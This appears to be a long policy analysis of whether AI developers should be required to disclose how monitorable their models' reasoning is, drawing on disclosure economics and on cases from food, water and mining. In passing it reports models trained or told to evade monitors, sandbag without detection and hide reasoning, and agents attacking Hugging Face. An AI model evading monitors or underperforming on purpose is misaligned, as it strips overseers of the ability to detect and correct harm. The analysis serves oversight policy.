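Regulators would have little need for a disclosure rule if developers published the same information anyway. A well-known argument in economics is that they would, because buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. The leading AI developers do publish a good deal about monitorability, some of it unflattering. But the argument probably doesn't explain why, because it assumes that buyers care about the quality in question.

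### Why silence should look like bad news

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their products will generally do so, even if the quality is poor. Economists call this process unraveling, and Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) calls the theory behind it the best-known theory of quality disclosure.

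Suppose 100 firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers will pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. If every firm kept quiet, buyers would expect average quality, and every product would sell for $50. A firm with a quality of 80 could then gain $30 by publishing its score, and every other firm above 50 would also gain by publishing.

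Once those firms publish, buyers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, so they will pay only $25 for a silent firm's product. The firms between 25 and 50 now do better by publishing, which lowers the price of a silent firm's product to $12.50. After seven rounds, every firm above 1 has published. In the end, only the worst firm gains nothing by publishing, so buyers know that a firm that stays silent is the worst one.

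The rounds don't have to happen one after another, because each firm can work out where the reasoning leads and publish at once. If the argument held, a law that made firms disclose would add cost and no information. It requires a lot, though. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions:

- Products differ on a single, well-defined scale of quality.
- Each seller knows its own quality, and buyers don't.
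- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The market is either a monopoly or competitive, with no strategic moves between rival sellers.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
- Buyers all have the same tastes.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Everyone knows how quality is distributed across the market.

Buyers must also be able to check what a seller discloses, or the worst firm could simply claim a score of 100.

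### What stops the unraveling

Even a modest cost of disclosure stops the process early. Suppose publishing costs $10, so a firm with a quality of 20 nets $10 by publishing. If all the firms below 20 stay silent, buyers will pay $10 for a silent firm's product, so the firm at 20 does equally well either way, and only firms above 20 gain by publishing. Jovanovic (1982) analyzed this kind of cost in a market with many sellers. Verrecchia (1983) applied similar reasoning to proprietary costs, the losses companies incur when their disclosures help competitors.

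Jovanovic also found that when firms stay silent only because disclosure costs money, a law that forces everyone to disclose is wasteful. In the example, the products of the silent firms are worth $10 on average and sell for $10. Forcing these firms to publish would cost each of them $10 without raising their combined revenue. Mandatory disclosure is less clearly wasteful if somebody would use the information to make a better choice or a better product.

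Sellers may also not know their own quality. Suppose publishing is free again, but half the firms, at every level of quality, have never tested their products. Buyers can't tell an untested firm from one that is hiding a bad result. If tested firms below about 41 stay silent, the silent group contains 50 untested firms with an average quality of 50 and about 21 tested firms with an average of about 21. The whole group averages about 41, so a tested firm at that level gains nothing by publishing. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits this result to Dye (1985), who showed that low-quality sellers can hide among uninformed ones.

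Even a few untested firms make it possible for others to hide bad results. If only 10 of the 100 firms had no result, tested firms that scored below about 24 could still hide among them. AI developers can do this easily because the tests are new. For example, when Google initially said nothing about Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its chain of thought, that was no sign that it was hiding a bad result, because the test didn't exist yet.

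Buyers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender revealed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so it made sense for senders to withhold bad news.

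In the example, suppose buyers value a silent firm's product halfway between $50, the average for all firms, and the true average for silent firms. Firms whose products are worth less than about $33 then stay silent, and their products sell for about $33 despite being worth about $17 on average. Customers for AI models may be slow to learn from experience, because major releases are infrequent and a customer may never find out what a silent developer knew.

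Salad dressing provides some evidence from a real market. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared supermarket sales before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, as unraveling predicts for the best products, but most higher-fat dressings did not. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and the fattiest ones lost a significant share of their sales once their makers had to label them.

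Labels were cheap and credible, so cost and lack of proof explain little of the failure to disclose. The loss of sales doesn't show that shoppers were naive, because even a shopper who correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabeled dressings would have underestimated the fat in the fattiest ones. The study shows that unraveling can lead many sellers to disclose and still leave the worst products hidden. This matters more for AI safety than for salad dressing, because the worst AI products may do most of the harm.

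Competition can also discourage firms with good products from disclosing. Hotz and Xiao (2009) showed that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, information can make buyers more sensitive to price. Firms then compete harder and earn less, so a firm with a high-quality product may not disclose its quality even if disclosure is free. Firms may also avoid drawing attention to a risk associated with the whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others. Similarly, an AI developer that advertised its model as the least likely to hide a plan would remind customers that models might hide plans.

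A seller with a good score today may also hesitate to publish it because buyers will expect another score later, which might be worse. This reason, which Dranove and Jin review, applies particularly well to monitorability because better pretraining tends to reduce it. A developer therefore has reason to expect its scores to fall, and a cautious one might prefer not to start publishing even while its scores are good.

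### Why a duty to disclose needs a duty to test

A law requiring developers to publish whatever monitorability results they have might leave the public with less information than before, because a developer can avoid having bad results by not running the tests. Dranove and Jin cite two papers, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994), as showing that mandatory disclosure can reduce the collection of information. They give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

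The 100 firms can illustrate this too. Suppose no firm knows its quality at first, and that half can test their products for $10 and the other half for $30. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests has a 59% chance of scoring above 41, in which case it publishes the result and sells for $71 on average. Otherwise it stays silent and sells for $41, the same price as a firm that hasn't tested. Testing therefore raises a firm's expected revenue by about $17, so the firms that can test for $10 do so and the others don't.

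If firms have to disclose every result, no firm in this example would pay for a test, because testing doesn't raise the price it can expect. Buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they pay it $50. A firm that tests and publishes also gets $50 on average, because bad results lower its price as much as good ones raise it.

| Rule | Firms that test | Firms that publish | Total cost of testing |
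|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 50 | About 29 | $500 |
| Duty to disclose any result | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Duty to test and disclose | 100 | 100 | $2,000 |

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied a fuller model in which each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. Firms that must disclose their results still gain from testing, because knowing the risk lets them choose a more profitable price. But they gain less than they would if they could withhold bad results, so fewer of them test. Either rule can be better for society. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers get more good news, which helps them choose safe products, but firms withhold the bad news that would steer buyers away from dangerous ones.

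Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to mandatory disclosure. In that model, sellers who can stay silent spend too much on information, and requiring them to disclose benefits society. The example shows how they can overspend. Buyers pay $50 per product on average whether or not anyone tests, so the $17 that a firm gains by testing comes entirely from firms that end up with a lower price. Testing only moves money between firms unless someone can use the result. Shavell therefore distinguishes information that only gives advance knowledge from information that can raise the value of what is sold. Monitorability results are often of the second kind, because a developer that learns of a problem early can change its training or delay a release.

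A government could avoid the loss of testing by requiring the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information. In practice, regulators know too little to do this well. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test the brake cables' durability. Mattress makers must test their products against a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

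A monitorability rule would have similar gaps. A regulator might require developers to test whether a monitor catches sabotage in coding tasks, but not whether the model can deliberately fail a biology exam. Developers would still run some tests for their own benefit, such as those that reveal cheating during training. They would be more likely to skip tests that mainly produce embarrassing results. In one such test, OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, then published how rarely its monitor detected this. A company that had to disclose every such result, but didn't have to run the test, might choose not to run it.

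If firms must pay for all the harm their products cause (strict liability), Polinsky and Shavell find that mandating disclosure makes no difference. Buyers don't need to know the risk because firms will compensate them, and firms raise the price of dangerous products to cover the compensation. Under negligence law, where firms pay only if they were careless, the original problem returns. Strict liability would be a poor substitute for disclosure of the gravest AI risks, because a developer can't compensate people for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

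### What the leading developers already report

Davies and Bearman offer the most careful account of what developers should disclose and what they already disclose. In their account, monitoring depends on five conditions. A model must need to write out its reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read the text, and the text must reflect what the model actually computed. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behavior, and must do better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. For each condition, they chose an indicator for developers to report every quarter or with each major release.

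They started with 21 candidates from research papers, company documents and other sources. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a proven method existed, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers were to agree. They then chose the best candidate or candidates for each condition, rather than those with the highest totals overall. Finally, they audited the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026.

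| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Total score | Audit result for all three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | 22 for access, 17 for architecture | Partial |
| Naturalness | An average legibility rating | 18 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from tests for three kinds of unfaithful reasoning | 19 to 20 | Partial |
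| Detection | The share of harmful behavior that evades the monitoring system | 19 | Partial |
| Uplift | How much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning | 16 | Full |

Davies and Bearman added architecture to the paper after an earlier version was published in July. They did so because looped models can write out some reasoning while doing more of it unseen, so the mere presence of a chain of thought might give false comfort.

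The scores are rough. The scale defined only 1 and 5, one author assigned the scores, and another reviewed them. About ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates. Dropping the score for developers' willingness, which might seem to favor what companies already like to publish, would not change the top choice for any condition, though uplift would still need the same tie-break. Verifiability mattered more. The item on how much pressure a developer puts on the reasoning text during training got full marks for informativeness but a total of only 12, partly because outsiders can't check it. A government with inspection powers might reasonably put that item back on the list.

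The audit found that all three developers made at least partial disclosures on every indicator. OpenAI was the first to report uplift as part of an ordinary release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, and all three companies now report it in full. But "partial" can mean that a company tested in only one area, published in a research paper instead of a system card, or offered summaries where the indicator requires raw reasoning.

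The pattern of disclosures is also less reassuring than their number. Outside access, which got full marks for verifiability, is only partial at every company. Uplift, the only indicator that all three report in full, scored 2 out of 5 on verifiability. Five indicators are too few to prove that companies prefer claims outsiders can't check, but unraveling theory would predict that preference if readers gave companies credit for unverified claims. The audit covered only three developers, so it can't show whether others with worse results have withheld them.

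Davies and Bearman deliberately specify what developers should disclose but not which test they should use. The researchers they consulted had urged this approach, which lets developers adopt better methods as they appear. Davies and Bearman also hope it will make the indicators harder to game. However, it lets a developer run several reasonable tests and publish the most flattering result. If three equally good tests gave a model scores of 45, 50 and 58, the company could report 58 without saying anything false. Dranove and Jin describe research by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showing that selective disclosure can bias published ratings even if every rating agency is unbiased.

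### Why OpenAI published bad news

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This was the fifth of seven safety points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), after the news that Astra was better aligned. OpenAI also said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

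OpenAI gave reasons besides Astra's better alignment for releasing the less monitorable model. It said that the worst results came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that it had found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it said takes significant compute.

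Simple unraveling could explain why OpenAI published the decline, if it expected readers to assume something worse from silence. Silence would have been unusually noticeable. OpenAI had reported monitoring results with earlier models, outsiders could measure some of the change themselves, and journalists were already reporting on Astra's architecture. Some of OpenAI's leaders had also publicly asked developers to measure and publish monitorability. These pressures would be much weaker for a developer that had never published a score and whose model attracted less attention.

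Outsiders cannot count the results that companies withhold, so one published decline is little evidence of how much bad news stays hidden. It does show that a leading developer will sometimes disclose bad news about monitorability without a law that specifically requires it. Google DeepMind did the same with Gemini 4 Argon in October.

Members of Congress reacted to OpenAI's disclosure with alarm. In his letter, sent six days after the release, Blumenthal accused the company of appearing to put performance and profit first, knowing that the changes could harm public safety. He gave it until September 24 to answer seven sets of questions, including whether it had rejected recommendations from its board's safety committee. Davies and Bearman also cite a press release from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on claims about the new model and called for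 an assessment of the risks of AI capabilities.

Blumenthal's letter shows how disclosure can harm a company more than the facts warrant. He wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring". OpenAI had actually reported that Astra was better at evading monitors, mostly when told to. A company that sees readers confuse ability with inclination may decide to publish less next time. Still, Google DeepMind published its own bad news the following month, so the letters evidently didn't stop every developer from disclosing.

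Lawmakers also doubted whether they could trust OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had limited the outside investigators to data from one week of the operation. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a follow-up letter that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release. The investigators themselves had warned that they couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Unraveling depends on proof. If important readers don't believe a disclosure, the company gets less credit for honesty and its rivals have less reason to disclose too.

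Davies and Bearman conclude from the episode that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. The letters could embarrass OpenAI but not force it to withdraw or redesign Astra. The disclosure may also have had an unwelcome effect on competitors. They learned that one of the leading developers had become less monitorable and had released its model anyway, rather than being assured that their rivals were staying monitorable.

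### When the people at risk are not the buyers

Several assumptions behind unraveling fail for AI models. Monitorability has no single scale, the tests are new and imprecise, and architectural details can be trade secrets. Better tests and confidential reporting could reduce these problems. The assumption that buyers will pay for quality is harder to meet, because much of the danger from an unmonitorable model falls on people who didn't buy it.

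According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. These customers have some reason to care about monitorability, since an agent working inside their systems could delete data or make an unauthorized payment. But OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to do these things, and a customer may reasonably care more about that than about how easily someone could detect a rare failure. If an agent attacks a third party, most of the harm falls on neither the developer nor the customer.

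Suppose the 100 firms' scores now measure monitorability. Each point prevents $1 of harm, of which only 10 cents would fall on the buyer. If both firms publish, the most monitorable model earns $10 more than the least monitorable one. If every firm is silent, buyers pay an extra $5 for the average level of monitorability. The most monitorable firm would therefore gain only $5 by publishing, so any disclosure cost above $5 would keep all the firms silent. In the earlier example, where buyers valued each point at a full dollar, a cost of $10 kept only the bottom fifth silent.

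Free and complete disclosure would not solve the problem either. If raising its score from 40 to 70 cost a developer $10 per sale and prevented $30 of harm, but let it charge only $3 more, the developer would leave the score at 40 and publish it honestly. OpenAI's decision to disclose Astra's decline and release the model anyway is consistent with this, although its belief that Astra was better aligned could also explain it.

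Food labels have a similar limit. Prepared Foods' *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* (2008), a reprint of a US Department of Agriculture article, reports that mandatory labels are usually better at giving buyers information they lack than at reducing harm to others or to the environment. A shopper who learns that a dressing is fatty can choose a healthier one. Likewise, if a business learns that a model is hard to monitor, it can keep the model away from its most sensitive systems, which protects the business but may do nothing for anyone else.

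Disclosure could still work through people other than customers. Employees might refuse to work on a model, insurers might charge more to cover it, and legislators might use the results to write a stricter rule. These groups could produce unraveling only if they penalized silence at least as heavily as bad news. In September, the senators sent their letters to a company that had published its results. A legislator who wanted more disclosure could write to the developers that had published nothing and ask why.

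Customers have even less influence over models that a developer uses only internally. Nobody outside the company buys these models, so no sale depends on whether the developer reports their monitorability. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not for sale, so a buyer who took silence about them as a bad sign could not have responded by refusing to buy them.

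## What mandatory disclosure has done in other industries

Developers may not disclose enough about monitorability unless the law makes them, but a disclosure law would achieve little if nobody acted on the reports. Governments have imposed disclosure laws on many other industries, and economists have measured the effects by comparing firms that had to report with similar firms that didn't. The best studies show that disclosure can change how firms behave. But the best-known benefit, a fall in food poisoning, may not have happened, and some firms seem to have improved without any pressure from the people who received their reports.

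### Investors

US law has required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish regular financial reports since 1934. In 1964, Congress extended this duty to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers instead of on an exchange). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, compared the newly covered companies with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation. Between the first proposal of the law and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than shares in the comparison group. Investors evidently valued something about the law, although part of their gain may have come at the expense of company insiders.

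Battalio and colleagues (2011) doubted that the law had done this. The dealers' association already required most of these companies to send shareholders certified accounts every year, so the law may have given investors little new information. The team also studied companies that announced a move to the New York Stock Exchange. Before 1964, such a move brought a new duty to report. If investors valued mandatory reporting, these announcements should have raised share prices more before 1964 than afterward, but the team found no significant difference.

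Small companies fared much worse under a similar rule. In 1999, regulators told companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small firms' shares, to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or leave. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that the rule forced more than 2,600 companies, about three-quarters of that market, onto the less regulated Pink Sheets, where their shares lost value and became harder to trade. Shares of companies that began to report became easier to trade. Companies that had already been reporting also gained, in both share price and ease of trading, compared with small companies on Nasdaq. Perhaps investors trusted the whole market more once every company in it had to report.

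Much the same thing happened in 2021, when the SEC barred dealers from publicly quoting prices for companies that published no current information. *When Disclosure Pays* (Bartlett and Honigsberg, 2025) followed more than 3,000 securities without such disclosures. About 800 firms began to disclose, and the rest lost their public quotes. Even the shares of firms that revealed a larger loss than in their previous report beat the market by an average of 19.5% over three days, according to Bartlett and Honigsberg's summary of the paper. Those firms also kept their public quotes, so the gain reflects the combined value of disclosure and a quote.

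A monitorability rule could divide developers in a similar way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish some results, and they might gain if rivals that publish less had to do the same. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting would look for an equivalent of the Pink Sheets. If the rule covered only released models, the obvious way to avoid it would be to keep the least monitorable models for internal use.

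### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window, based on their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but restaurants had not had to show customers the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, tracked 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display the card, and scores there rose almost as much. Unraveling would predict this, but those restaurants may also have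 expected display to become mandatory soon.

Scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They used the rest of California as one comparison group and admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food as another. By this measure, grading cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, counted nearly 30 places around the world that later adopted restaurant grading. In 61% of the adoption debates they found, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

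Ho and colleagues then extended the data, which had covered only 1995 to 1999, and found another explanation. Around 1994, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. The outbreak was subsiding as Los Angeles introduced its grades. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles but by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. The team also applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their grading policy during the period, and found the same apparent effect.

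Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles still stood out compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spilled over to neighboring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) showed that adding just two earlier years of data removed the evidence of any effect on admissions. The critics have the stronger case, because an egg-borne outbreak explains why counties with and without grades improved together. This evidence doesn't show that grading prevented illness, though it may have prevented some.

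The critics did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. If those findings hold, restaurants earned better grades and diners rewarded them, but there is no clear sign that fewer people fell ill. The grades themselves may be part of the reason. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious shortcomings in how grading worked in practice. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, Ho's work found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

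Customers respond to hygiene information when it is easy to see. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a study in San Francisco, conducted with the city and the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to others. A prominent alert for the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced them by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

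### Drinking water and mines

Water suppliers provide the strongest evidence that disclosure can reduce a public hazard. A 1996 law required US community water systems to publish a yearly report for customers that lists any violations of drinking water standards. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that larger utilities, which had to mail the reports directly to customers, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%.

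A later national study, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead's *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), followed 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. Systems with more than 500 customers had to publish their reports, while smaller ones only had to provide them on request. The researchers matched each larger system with a similar smaller one and compared how their violations changed. Publication cut violations of health standards by about a third, or roughly 4 violations a year for every 100 systems. The reduction lasted for all four years they could observe. Mailing the report or posting it online had no consistent extra effect.

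Customers probably did not cause this improvement. Almost every water system is a local monopoly, so an unhappy household can't switch to another. The researchers roughly estimate that utilities would lose only about 3% of their sales even if every household bought bottled water to drink. If voters had been pressing the utilities to improve, the researchers would expect the effect to vary with customers' income, race or politics, but it didn't do so in any consistent way. They think it more likely that utility staff learned to prevent violations and made lasting changes to equipment or procedures. The utilities had already been reporting their violations to the federal government for years, so they learned nothing new about how many they had, but the new duty may have made the violations harder to ignore.

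This evidence has weaknesses too. The effect disappeared in one check that left out systems with more than 10,000 customers, which suggests that it came from the larger systems. State governments correctly report only about 76% of health violations to the federal database. Utilities can also avoid finding violations by choosing when and where to sample, and the national study could not test whether they did.

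The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mostly about financial regulation, required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, but the requirement brought them to a new audience. As Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* points out, this provision had little to do with the SEC's traditional job of protecting investors.

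Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Labor productivity also fell, so the mines seem to have given up some output for safety, though an early version of the study described the productivity evidence as only suggestive.

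Investors reacted to the reports. Another early version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent-danger order, which inspectors issue when a hazard could soon kill or seriously injure someone. For a company worth $5 billion, that is a loss of about $20 million, enough to pay for a good deal of safety work.

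### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against mandated disclosure in a paper, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), and a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and few people object to it. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, firms have to present it well, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it. If each of the five steps succeeded 70% of the time, disclosure would work only 17% of the time.

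Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the last steps are especially likely to fail. People receive far more disclosures than they could read, and many are long and technical. People often lack the background to interpret what they read, and may not want to make the decision themselves. Shortening the documents does not help much, because a simple summary of a complicated choice tends to leave out what matters. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also worry that disclosure lets lawmakers feel they have dealt with a problem when they could have regulated it directly.

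Restaurant grades once seemed to be an exception to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against mandatory disclosure. Ho and colleagues recount that the two once described the grades as an effective "emblem of simplification" but later grew skeptical of the fall in illness. The reanalysis therefore strengthens their case. The water and mine disclosures fit it less well, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize documents meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or consenting to surgery. A water utility can improve without its customers reading its disclosures, so the improvement isn't evidence that customers read them.

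Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil agree that disclosure often fails, but think the failures are predictable. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they argue that it works when people use the information in their ordinary decisions and firms take those responses into account in their own. People must be able to understand the information when they need it, and have a reason and a way to act on it. The firm must then notice how people respond and be able to improve. Restaurant grades were their model, since diners see the letter at the door and can easily eat somewhere else.

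Later evidence also fits this theory poorly. Diners behaved as it predicts, but the health benefit is now in doubt. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead note that Fung, Graham and Weil expected the effect for water to weaken over time, because utilities gained little from disclosure and no organized citizens' groups were pressing them. The effect did not weaken. The Transparency Policy Project also says the water reports improved little in scope, quality or use over the years. The effect therefore seems to have lasted even though the reports were mediocre and few customers used them.

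| Disclosure | Who probably responded | Measured effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports, larger companies, 1964 | Investors | Share returns 11.5% to 22.1% higher | Many companies already sent out accounts |
| Financial reports, small companies, 1999 | Investors | Easier trading for companies that reported | About three-quarters of the market left |
| Restaurant grades | Diners and restaurants | Scores up 5%; revenue 5% higher with an A than a B | No clear effect on illness |
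| Water quality reports | Utility staff | Health violations down by a third | Some violations go unreported |
| Mine safety in financial reports | Investors and managers | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% | Size of the loss in productivity |

In these cases, public understanding mattered less than attention from someone with influence over the firm, such as an investor, a customer or an employee. The firms also knew how to improve. A utility with bacteria in its water can disinfect more or buy better equipment, and a mine owner can repair what the inspector cited.

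Disclosure in these three industries also built on existing safety rules. Water reports and mine records listed breaches of standards that the government could enforce, and restaurants already had to pass inspections before grading began. There is no legal standard of monitorability, so a developer would not risk a penalty for a bad score. Finally, disclosure works better when firms can't avoid it by moving to a less regulated market, as is the case for water systems. Most of the small companies on the Bulletin Board made such a move.

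### Who would use a monitorability score

Business customers are the most obvious readers of a developer's scores. A large company could have its security staff study them, then choose another supplier or insist on installing its own monitor. But it would mainly be protecting itself, not the outsiders who could bear much of the harm.

The restaurant grades suggest how weak this pressure might be. Diners risk their own health, yet the difference between an A and a B was worth only 5% of revenue. Suppose a developer takes in $20 billion a year and could save $1 billion by switching to a less monitorable design. If its customers reacted as strongly as diners, it would lose $1 billion in revenue, which would cancel out the savings. If they bore a tenth of the harm and reacted a tenth as strongly, it would lose $100 million and still gain $900 million overall.

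Insurers are more willing than most customers to read technical reports, and they could charge more for hard-to-monitor models or refuse to cover them. Their interest in preventing accidents matches the public's only up to the policy limit. An insurer that would pay at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether the total damage is $1 billion or $50 billion. Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, and so far they have few from which to learn how much a low monitorability score adds to the risk.

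Investors responded to danger at mines, where an imminent-danger order is bad news for the owner. But they might buy an AI developer's shares when its monitorability score falls, because a lower score could mean that the developer has found a cheaper or more capable design. A large pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies still has some reason to press the developer to keep its models monitorable, because the fund would lose money if the developer's agents damaged the other companies.

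Regulators come closest to sharing the interests of the people at risk, although governments may also want their own country's developers to stay ahead. A regulator could compare scores across companies, ask why a score had fallen and commission its own tests. It could use several years of scores to decide where to set a binding standard. Without legal powers, it could do little more than the senators who wrote to OpenAI about Astra. A disclosure law would work better if it gave an agency authority to respond to bad results.

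Rival developers would understand the scores best, but they would use them to protect their own profits. As in the example of two competing developers, the same report could slow a race or start one, depending on what it contains and how large the monitorability tax is.

The water studies suggest that the most important readers of a disclosure might be the developer's own employees. If a company had to publish a score with every major model, an executive would have to explain each decline before the release, and researchers who had argued against a design could cite the score. These employees may care about public safety, but the company also pays them to produce capable models on time.

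This kind of internal pressure works only if staff know how to improve the score honestly. OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its chain of thought, so its engineers can't fix the cause as a utility would fix a leaking pipe. They could choose a shallower architecture, have the model reason at greater length or try a training method such as Bakker and Anwar's. They could also train the model's reasoning against the monitor used in the test. A disclosure law would need to make that shortcut less attractive than the honest remedies.

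### Where the comparison breaks down

Restaurant and mine inspectors can see hazards directly, such as a dirty counter or a weak roof, and a laboratory can find bacteria in a water sample. A monitorability score measures the hazard only indirectly, and Astra's scores fell while its behavior improved on several of OpenAI's tests. Government inspectors also produced the records for restaurants and mines, while AI developers mostly test their own models.

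The harms in other industries are also common enough to count. The national water study drew on more than 60,000 health violations over 12 years. Even with that many cases, harm to people can still be hard to measure. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomized trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and the surrounding county, they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even a 20% reduction would have been hard to detect.

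Serious AI accidents are much rarer. Suppose there were 10 a year and a disclosure law prevented 2 of them. Chance alone would often produce a change of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need data from about 35 years before the law, covering 350 accidents, and from another 35 years after it. This assumes that nothing else about AI changed in that time.

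Other things would change around the time a national monitorability law passed, and there might be no good comparison group to separate their effects from the law's. Economists still disagree about the effects of the original US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, partly because those laws covered every exchange-traded company at once. A monitorability law would likewise cover all the leading developers, of which there are only a handful. If accidents then fell, the cause might be the law, better training methods or the end of a temporary problem, like the salmonella outbreak in California.

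A government could make the effects somewhat easier to measure by phasing the law in. It could require some developers to report a year before others, or set a threshold based on computing power, as the water law did with the number of customers. With so few developers, the government would still learn little about the effect on accidents, but it could learn whether companies that had to report chose different architectures, spent more on monitoring or caught more planted misbehavior than companies that did not yet have to.

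## How a regulator could verify compliance

AI developers run most monitorability tests themselves and hold nearly all the evidence, so a regulator would need ways to check a model's reported score and architecture, how the developer trained it, and whether the promised monitor is running. Outsiders can check scores fairly easily once they can read the model's raw reasoning. Training practices are much harder to check, even though training pressure on the reasoning text is the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning.

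### What would confirm each claim

An inspector can check a score by repeating the test. Davies and Bearman rated legibility scores and all three kinds of faithfulness test 4 out of 5 for how easily outsiders could verify them. The inspector needs the raw chain of thought for these tests, because a summary may leave out the passage the test is meant to detect. The inspector doesn't need the model's weights, design or training data, so the developer can keep those secret.

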